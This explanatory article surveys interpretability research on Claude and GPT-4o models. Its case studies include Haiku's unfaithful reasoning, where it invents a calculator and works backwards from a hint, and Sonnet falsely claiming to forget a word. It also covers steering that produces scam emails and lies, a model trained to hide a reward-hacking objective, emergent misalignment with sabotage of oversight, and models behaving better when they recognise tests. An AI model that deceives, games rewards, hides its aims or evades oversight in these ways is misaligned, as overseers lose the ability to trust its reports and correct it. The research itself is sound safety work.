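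A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain it reliably, so the team makes a corrected version for each prompt it studies. It runs the original model, records the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and adds these errors back as constants. It also holds constant the factors the model uses to rescale its activations and the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. The corrected version, called a local replacement model, produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

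A transcoder with useless features would pass the same test, because the error terms would supply whatever it missed, so this agreement isn't evidence that the features explain anything. The corrected version is useful because the remaining connections between features involve only multiplication and addition, which makes them easy to calculate.

### Tracing Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on this prompt.

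The graph has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output. An edge measures how much one node directly contributes to another. For a feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, the contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(\mathbf{d}^{\ell}_{s}\right)^{\top} \mathbf{J}_{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

The sum is the weight of the connection between features $s$ and $t$. In it, $a_s$ is the value of feature $s$, and $\mathbf{d}^{\ell}_{s}$ is the direction that feature $s$ adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The matrix $\mathbf{J}_{\ell}$ carries that direction forward through the fixed attention patterns and the residual stream, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ responds to.

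Suppose a "Texas" feature has a value of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the word "Austin" (the numbers are invented). The "Texas" feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the "say Austin" feature. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the "say Austin" feature receives 4 in total, half of it from "Texas".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges, rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and puts the results in a matrix $\mathbf{N}$. It then adds up the paths of every length:

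$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{N} + \mathbf{N}^2 + \mathbf{N}^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{N})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

In the invented example, "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin". If the output "Austin" receives 60% of its input from "say Austin" and 20% directly from "Texas", and "Texas" has no other routes to the output, the total influence of "Texas" is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The algorithm keeps the nodes with the most influence. Ameisen and colleagues typically reduced the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

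A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group them by hand. They label each feature after reading the text on which it fires, then combine features that play the same role on this prompt. One Texas feature fires on text about the state's laws and government, but only the state matters here, so they group it with the other Texas features. The team tried automatic methods, but none could produce all the groups it needed.

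In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both paths lead to "say Austin". But "Dallas" features also connect directly to the answer, so Haiku seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test the graph on Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues finished labeling and grouping the features before measuring any effects. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values.

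| Change made inside Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, while "Texas" barely changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Haiku completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

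For the last test, the team found the California features by tracing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. This result is the most convincing of the four because the swap produced the one answer that the two-step explanation predicts, whereas inhibiting features could spoil an answer in many ways. Features for places other than US states had to be injected more strongly, which may mean that they fit less naturally into this circuit.

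Some of the other effects are less informative than they look. The team applies its changes over a range of layers with the attention patterns fixed. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same arithmetic as the graph, so it is almost certain to match the graph's prediction. Effects further along the chain are stronger tests, especially the change in Haiku's answer.

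### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming poem, which ended in "grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected Haiku to improvise until the end of the line and only then choose a rhyming word, as a model that produces one word at a time could do.

When they traced the word "rabbit" backwards, they found important features active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", through features for comparisons. So Haiku appeared to choose earlier words that would lead to the planned ending.

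Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku write a different line that ended in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" produced a line that ended in "green". The same intervention at other tokens did not change the final word, which is strong evidence that the line break matters to the choice of that word.

The team also tested its intervention on a random sample of 25 poems by adding features for "rabbit" and "green". Haiku ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. This shows that Haiku can generally write towards a word supplied at the line break, but it doesn't show how often Haiku chooses such a word by itself. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

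### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that it computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the total at roughly 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

The second route depends on features that act like entries in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason for such an intermediate step. A transcoder feature adds up the contributions of its inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold, which can be taken as zero here. Suppose a single feature could recognise a sum of 5 directly, so that it fired on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If $p$ and $q$ are the contributions of the first and second number, then

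$$[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]$$

Both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

When the team inhibited the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The answer stayed roughly the same size, but its last digit changed to 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, inhibiting the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. The two routes are well supported, because inhibiting one left the other mostly intact, but the account isn't precise enough to predict every wrong answer.

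The team could also check its labels for addition features unusually thoroughly, by running all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when each feature fired. It found that it had mislabelled many features when it had only samples of ordinary text to go by. For example, it had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible input for a concept such as refusal, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

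### Written reasoning that doesn't match the computation

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. But the graph contained the same two parallel routes as before. Haiku had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

Lindsey and colleagues examined this kind of mismatch more closely with harder problems. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph matched its written steps, with features for the square root of 64 leading to the answer. The team then asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the team couldn't rule out that its method had missed one.

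In a third version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which it would next multiply by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer and presented the result as a calculation.

Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the team changed the number that the user suggested, Haiku's reasoning always arrived at the new number on the cosine problem, but Haiku kept the correct answer on the square root problem.

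Anyone could have run that last test without looking inside the model, and it would have revealed that Haiku depended on the hint. The graph also showed the route by which the hint affected the answer, but not why Haiku attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledged that they had a clear idea of what they might find, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

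### Languages, unfamiliar names and diagnoses

Haiku used many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Twenty of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit were active in all three languages. When the team replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the question, although the team had to set the new features to about six times their strength in the English prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Researchers who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much Haiku shares features between languages.

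Another case concerned invented answers. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default when Haiku talks to a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku normally says it doesn't know which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the team activated the features for a known answer, Haiku named a sport, such as chess. But activating the "unknown name" features on a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan didn't make Haiku decline to answer. Many of these interventions also needed to be very strong, so the team concluded that it had identified only part of the mechanism.

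Given a description of a pregnant patient's symptoms, Haiku suggested asking about changes in her vision. The description never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited those features, Haiku suggested asking about appetite instead, a question that fit another diagnosis whose features had also been active. They also traced how Haiku handles harmful requests.

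### Prompts the method can't explain

The researchers selected these cases from their successes. They estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found the share hard to quantify. They said that even in the successful cases, their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures arise because the method fixes the attention patterns. A graph can show information moving from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later stopped at "Aunt". The graph traced the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but left out how an induction head had found it. Anthropic had already explained this step in two-layer models, and the team conceded that the new method might count as a regression in this respect.

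A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended led to the same problem. Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. Working by hand, the team then found three features that fire on correct options and affect the answer, but they still had to guess at much of the mechanism.

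Researchers have since worked on this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and include them in attribution graphs. How much an attention head draws on an earlier token depends on a comparison between that token and the current one, so an explanation has to consider pairs of features, one from each token. If 100 features are active on each token, that makes 10,000 pairs for a single head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead divides the space in which a head makes this comparison into a small number of interpretable components.

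Error terms cause a different kind of failure because they affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. On one prompt for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output was traced back to words in the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% was traced back to words in the same prompt. For Haiku, a request with scrambled spelling produced almost nothing but error terms on the scrambled words, so the team couldn't trace the response back to those words.

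The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although the model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. For example, it answers the question about Michael Jordan because the features for being unable to answer stay inactive. The researchers found this by comparing that prompt with one about Michael Batkin, but they might not know which prompts to compare when studying an unfamiliar behaviour.

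The transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was fairly high, at 0.72. But when they made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, the effects matched well only for the next layer or so, then increasingly diverged.

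*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies one way this can happen, using a toy model with a known circuit. Where the model computed something in several steps, the transcoder could replace them with a sum of single-step calculations that gave the same result, and common sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different explanations of the same behaviour.

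This bias would tend to hide intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to have produced the Texas step in the Dallas example. The swap to California is also evidence for that step. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because it could be either a real shortcut in Haiku or a result of the transcoder merging two steps into one.

Human labour also limits the method, as Casper had predicted. Lindsey and colleagues found that an experienced person could often spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with follow-up tests taking additional time. Anthropic said the work took a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, and that both the method and the analysis would have to improve to handle the thousands of words that reasoning models write. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*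 (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work of grouping features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that process images as well as text, but human experts still derived the final circuits.

Haiku was a production model, but it was the lightweight one in Anthropic's range, so these results don't show how well the method works on the largest systems. Much of the public follow-up uses smaller models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, for which Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers open transcoders.

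### From one prompt to the whole model

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs because a model might answer a similar question differently. Haiku worked out Texas before answering Austin, but the graph can't establish that it answers every question about state capitals the same way.

A feature that reappears in other settings gives some reason to generalise. The "6 plus 9" feature also fired when Haiku was about to write 1995 as the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the team replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if Haiku was using the same arithmetic in both settings.

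Generalising is harder when a concept has many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the features narrower still, so the graphs for two prompts could have no features in common even if the model was doing much the same thing on both.

In principle, researchers could read the connections between features directly from the transcoder's parameters instead of working prompt by prompt. This worked reasonably well for addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features that fire on sums. Elsewhere, they mostly found the connections hard to understand. Many of the strongest connections link features that never fire together, which is the interference that Olah had listed among his hurdles. The method also completely misses connections that depend on attention.

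A graph, like a dictionary, is therefore more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. The cosine case, a single tested example, is enough to prove that a model's reasoning can misrepresent what the model did. But Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their method found no problems, this should only very modestly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous, because there was a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

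## Safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic hoped that dictionaries would help it find the parts of a model linked to harmful behaviour. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, bias, flattery, insecure code and biological weapons. The critics had asked what use such a discovery would be. The obvious use for a deception feature would be to catch a model deceiving people, but the 2024 study was a long way from doing so, and Anthropic's own follow-up experiments gave mixed results.

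### How the team searched

The researchers searched the dictionaries for particular features. The simplest way was to give Sonnet a single prompt about a concept and read the automatically generated labels of the features that activated most strongly.

Those features were often about punctuation or a particular word. The team then used several prompts on the same concept, kept the features that fired on all of them, and discarded any that also fired on a "negative" prompt without the concept. To study how Sonnet represents itself, for example, they asked it questions such as "How do you feel?" and discarded features that also fired on a question about the weather. The team sometimes had Claude write the prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. To find a feature for unsafe code, they fitted a simple classifier to the features' activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable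 programs.

The researchers could also look at the nearest neighbours of a feature they already had, because features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. Or they could use attribution to estimate which features had contributed to Sonnet's answer. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in Sonnet's refusal was one that fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

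Most of these searches began with a concept the researchers already had in mind. They were likely to find a match because, as Templeton and colleagues pointed out, Sonnet's vast training text surely included countless stories about betrayal and killer robots. A successful search is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary would help an auditor notice a danger nobody had thought of. Attribution depends less on guessing the right concept, but someone still has to choose which of the model's answers to explain.

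### What happened when the team forced the features

The team tested many of the features by steering. The steering strengths below are multiples of each feature's highest value on the dictionary's training text.

| Family | Feature | Strength | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | Wrote a program that copied text into a block of memory one byte too small |
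| Unsafe code | Errors in code | 3 | Reported an error in a correct program |
| Bias | Awareness of gender bias in professions | 5 | Completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and explained that most nurses have been women |
| Bias | Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Sycophancy | Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user an unmatched genius for "inventing" the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
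| Deception | Secrecy | 5 | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Dangerous content | Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email |

The code-error feature has the best support of these because the team both raised and lowered its activation. With the feature set to −5, Sonnet predicted what a buggy program would have printed without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, Sonnet rewrote the program correctly, although this result was sensitive to the prompt's wording.

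Steering can also undo a safeguard. In the scam email example, the user asked only for an email requesting money, which Sonnet normally refused to write. With the feature forced on, Sonnet wrote one asking the recipient for $1,000,000.

The team listed dozens of other features that might matter for safety, including ones for seizing power, biding one's time and developing biological weapons. Most had only a short description, usually written by Claude.

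As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, forcing a feature far beyond its usual range is a good way to check its label but shows little about how Sonnet normally behaves. Each result shows that changing one feature can cause a behaviour, but not that Sonnet tends to behave that way or that the same feature is responsible when it does. Templeton and colleagues made a similar point about the racist abuse, which they compared to forcing the model to do something it had been trained to resist strongly.

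### The forgotten word

In an experiment that came closer to the intended use, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet claimed that it had, which was untrue because a transformer can't erase text that is still in its input.

The researchers found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before Sonnet's final response. When they clamped it to twice its highest observed value, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

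This intervention was milder than most of the others, and the team had not expected the internal-conflict feature to be involved. Templeton and colleagues cited it as something they might have missed had they looked only for concepts chosen in advance. Dictionaries have this advantage because they are trained without a list of concepts to find.

But the team identified the lie without the feature. It had chosen a prompt that reliably produced a false answer, and knew from how transformers work that the answer was false. The feature also fires on text about people torn over a decision, and its neighbours include features for legal conflict, trade-offs and guilt. An auditor who saw it fire in an unfamiliar conversation would have little reason to suspect a lie. To judge whether the feature helps detect lies, the auditor would need to know how often it fires when Sonnet tells the truth.

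### From a deception feature to a lie detector

Anthropic's researchers proposed using such techniques to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. For deception, several steps are missing between finding that Sonnet has a feature for it and being able to tell when Sonnet deceives.

To reveal the model's own lies, a deception feature would have to track what the model itself is doing. Segerie's point about a feature for guns applies here, since even an honest model needs a concept of deception to follow a detective story. Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They also trained their dictionaries on text that included none of the assistant's conversations, where its own lies would appear.

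The feature would also have to fire whenever the model deceives. The team had struggled to measure this kind of reliability even for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. To measure it for deception, researchers would need many examples in which they knew the model was deceiving someone.

False alarms matter just as much when deception is rare. Suppose a model deceives users in one reply out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 1% of honest replies (these numbers are invented). In a million replies, the monitor would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

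Sonnet's answers to questions about itself show how such false alarms could arise. The features that fired included ones for ghosts, being trapped, saying "I'm fine" insincerely, and an AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. The team warned that this didn't mean Sonnet had malicious goals. It might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

Even a feature that passed these tests in the laboratory might stop working elsewhere. Researchers would have to know whether the model uses the feature to produce a deceptive answer or whether the feature just tends to be active when the model gives one. Templeton and colleagues thought a truly satisfactory analysis would probably require tracing the circuits involved. Researchers would also have to show that the connection holds in situations unlike those already tested, since a monitor is most valuable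 when a model behaves differently after release.

The team didn't claim to have taken these steps. It wrote that its work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful. It wanted to learn which features fire during jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and in models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. It also warned that a feature's effect on behaviour might differ from what one would expect from the text that activates it, though it hadn't yet seen this happen.

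### Steering tested on bias

Anthropic did see that problem in October 2024, when its *Evaluating feature steering* replaced chosen conversations with standard tests. The researchers picked 29 features from the largest Sonnet dictionary, most of them related to social bias or politics, and ran every test on every feature. They set each feature's steering factor to nine values between −20 and 20.

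Two of the tests measured ability, using general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark and biomedical questions from PubMedQA. The others measured bias. The BBQ benchmark covers nine kinds of social bias, and a second set of questions asked for opinions on abortion and immigration.

For all 29 features, Sonnet's accuracy held up fairly well at factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers used the steering method from the May paper, so the factors are probably in the same units. If so, many of the May demonstrations were at the edge of the usable range, and the scam email and the racist abuse were well beyond it. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example of steering beyond this range. At a factor of 12, Sonnet stopped completing the sentence about a nurse and talked about men in elementary teaching instead.

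Within the usable range, some features had the effects expected from their labels. Raising the feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising a feature for left-wing politics reduced it by 47.

Other effects were harder to predict. The feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10%, although a reader might expect awareness to lower it. The automatic label described what the text was about, not which way the feature would shift Sonnet's answers. The feature raised the age-bias score even more, by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, whereas a feature for immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9 points.

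The most encouraging results came from two features, one for impartiality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Raising either one tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in BBQ. At a factor of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature cut the age-bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy. Raising the impartiality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. The evaluation had weaknesses. It covered only 29 of millions of features and relied on multiple-choice questions, and its scores were noisy because it sampled only ten answers per question. Steering also affected how Sonnet processed the questions, not only how it answered them. But *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a concurrent study of another use of steering, described similar findings.

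For safety, the unpredictable effects matter more than the loss of accuracy. An engineer who turned down a deception feature could change something unrelated without noticing, and would have to test the model broadly to find out.

### Cheaper ways to steer

Anthropic made two small comparisons with methods that don't need a dictionary. In the May study, the team took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked. For each one, it built a steering direction from the few prompts it had used to find the feature, or from similar ones:

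$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{negative}}$$

Here each $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average middle-layer activation on the last token of each prompt, taken over either the prompts that contain the concept or those that lack it. If the prompts with the concept average (3, 4) and those without it average (3, 1), the direction is the difference, (0, 3). Subtracting cancels whatever the two averages share.

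Adding this direction to Sonnet's activations worked about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. It failed in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors.

The comparison favoured features, because the team had picked only cases where features worked and the simpler method had just one or two examples of each kind to learn from. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that this method might do as well or better with more examples, and that they had adjusted its strength by hand. They argued that a dictionary has a different advantage, because once it is trained, finding another feature takes only a prompt or two, whereas the usual methods may need a new dataset for every concept.

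The October researchers also tried the simpler method of telling Sonnet what views to hold. Sonnet gave anti-abortion answers 13% of the time when the prompt described general support for abortion rights, and 83% of the time when it described general opposition. That is a wider range than the anti-abortion feature produced. Prompting wasn't entirely predictable either, since a prompt describing strong opposition led to anti-abortion answers only 68% of the time.

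Prompts about abortion also changed Sonnet's answers about immigration. Sonnet gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time with a prompt that generally supported abortion rights, and 51% of the time with one that generally opposed them. The side effect of the anti-abortion feature may therefore partly reflect political views that often appear together in Sonnet's training text, and not just a fault in steering. Durmus and colleagues thought the choice between steering and prompting wasn't clear-cut, but steering had shown no clear advantage over a sentence of instructions.

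### Features as classifiers of harmful requests

A monitor doesn't have to change a model's behaviour, so features might still be useful for detecting harmful requests. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested this on prompts related to biological weapons. They trained simple classifiers on either feature values or the model's raw activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting.

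On Sonnet, the feature classifier did best on prompts generated for the experiment when it used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On the dataset described as human, a classifier using raw activations did slightly better. The generated prompts contained misleading patterns that a classifier could learn, so the human dataset is probably the better guide to real use.

Features had a clearer advantage when the team translated the prompts into other languages or encoded them differently. In one test, the feature classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier scored 0.90. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

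The feature classifier was also easier to inspect. The researchers read the text that activated its most important features and found that one responded to certain formatting instructions, which the classifier counted as evidence that a request was harmless. These instructions were common in the generated training data but unrelated to whether a request was dangerous. The researchers used this finding to write prompts that fooled both kinds of classifier. Prompts based on a similar inspection of the raw activations were much less effective, which suggests that the features helped the researchers find a real weakness.

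This is a practical use for a dictionary, but it took preparation. The team added extra biology text to the dictionaries' training data, which improved the classifiers on most of the datasets. Auditors could do the same only for a danger they already knew about. The team also found that the features were interpretable only when the dictionary and the classifier used the same conversation format as the model. The dictionaries from May were trained without assistant conversations, so they would be a poor starting point for monitoring a chatbot.

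Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline and thought them preferable where accuracy matters most. They trained another classifier on only the part of Sonnet's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as the one trained on features. The team suspected that the L1 penalty had shrunk the feature values and left traces of every feature in the error, but didn't investigate further. Whatever the cause, a monitor that used only the features would have ignored information about harmful requests in the rest of the activation.

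## Interpretability in audits of production models

Templeton and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they searched Claude 3 Sonnet for a deception feature, but an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began to try interpretability tools in that situation, on models they had trained to misbehave and on models they were about to release. The tools pass this test if they lead researchers to something important that the researchers didn't already know, and if other evidence then supports it. In many of the published cases, though, researchers had already noticed the behaviour and used the tools to explain it.

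### A model trained to hide its objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The researchers compared white-box access, which lets auditors examine a model's internal computations, with black-box access, which lets them see only its inputs and outputs.

The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that aimed for high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for answers that tell users to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases without admitting it. To succeed, an auditor had to work out that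 the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, and noticing chocolate in an unlikely recipe was not enough.

Auditors could find the objective, but early successes depended crucially on access to the training data, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study of the same model. In a follow-up, Bricken and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that the first autoencoder worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

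A successful audit here was a discovery, since the auditor didn't know the objective in advance. Its success is weaker evidence that anyone needed a dictionary, because an auditor with the documents can search them directly. An accidental flaw would also rarely come with documents that describe it.

### The persona feature in GPT-4o

OpenAI started from a misbehaviour discovered by Betley and colleagues, who finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

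To find out what had changed inside the model, the team compared it before and after finetuning. It used a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer, trained on part of the model's pretraining data. The team ran both versions on 44 questions that can bring out misalignment, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\;\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\;\text{before}}$$

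The team then steered the original GPT-4o with each of 1,000 features chosen for their large increases. It kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The most effective one, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Several of the others fire on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

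Raising the activation of the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned versions. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the team's main comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. Finetuning on bad advice would strengthen the malicious characters, because they are more likely to give such advice. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misbehaviour would spread.

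The team used the dictionary to find a new explanation for a known problem, but it also found support for that explanation without looking inside a model. When it trained the reasoning model o3-mini to give wrong answers, the model's chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The team also almost eliminated the misalignment without using the feature, by finetuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code.

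The feature may be more useful as an early warning. When the team mixed good and bad finetuning data, the feature became more active with only 5% bad data, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. But these were separate models, and nobody showed that the ones with 5% bad data had anything wrong with them. A model trained to cheat on coding problems is stronger evidence. It also scored zero on the main test while the feature was more active, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight than before.

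Wang and colleagues described their audit as relatively straightforward, because the misbehaviour was known and easy to measure and the finetuning was brief. They also tried ranking features using only the finetuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who suspected nothing would therefore have had a short list to read, but the team didn't test whether such an auditor would have picked out the right features. They also reported making faster progress with sparse autoencoders than with simpler ways of finding directions, which is useful to know, although it doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

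The result has since held up on other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after finetuning. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and lowered the rate in misaligned models to nearly normal.

It is harder to tell whether such features cause the change or just describe it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists and by comparing each intervention with a matched random one. OpenAI's study met the first condition only in part. Its dictionary was trained on ordinary pretraining data, but the team chose the features by looking at misaligned models.

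### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic made a similar comparison before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The safety report published with the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release white-box audit of a frontier language model.

Anthropic already knew from the model's answers that the model had become more likely during training to say it was being tested. This tendency, called evaluation awareness, can make safety tests misleading, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers can set aside the answers in which the model mentions a test, but that doesn't help if it also recognises tests without mentioning them.

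The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests that give the model a chance to misbehave, features for fake or fictional content were among those that strengthened most. Features for harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs weakened, which Anthropic took as a sign of real improvement.

The team then steered the model away from 14 directions related to evaluation awareness. Ten were dictionary features. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation.

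| Type of test | Share of answers that mentioned a test | Misconduct without steering | Highest rate of misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented situations with an opportunity for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

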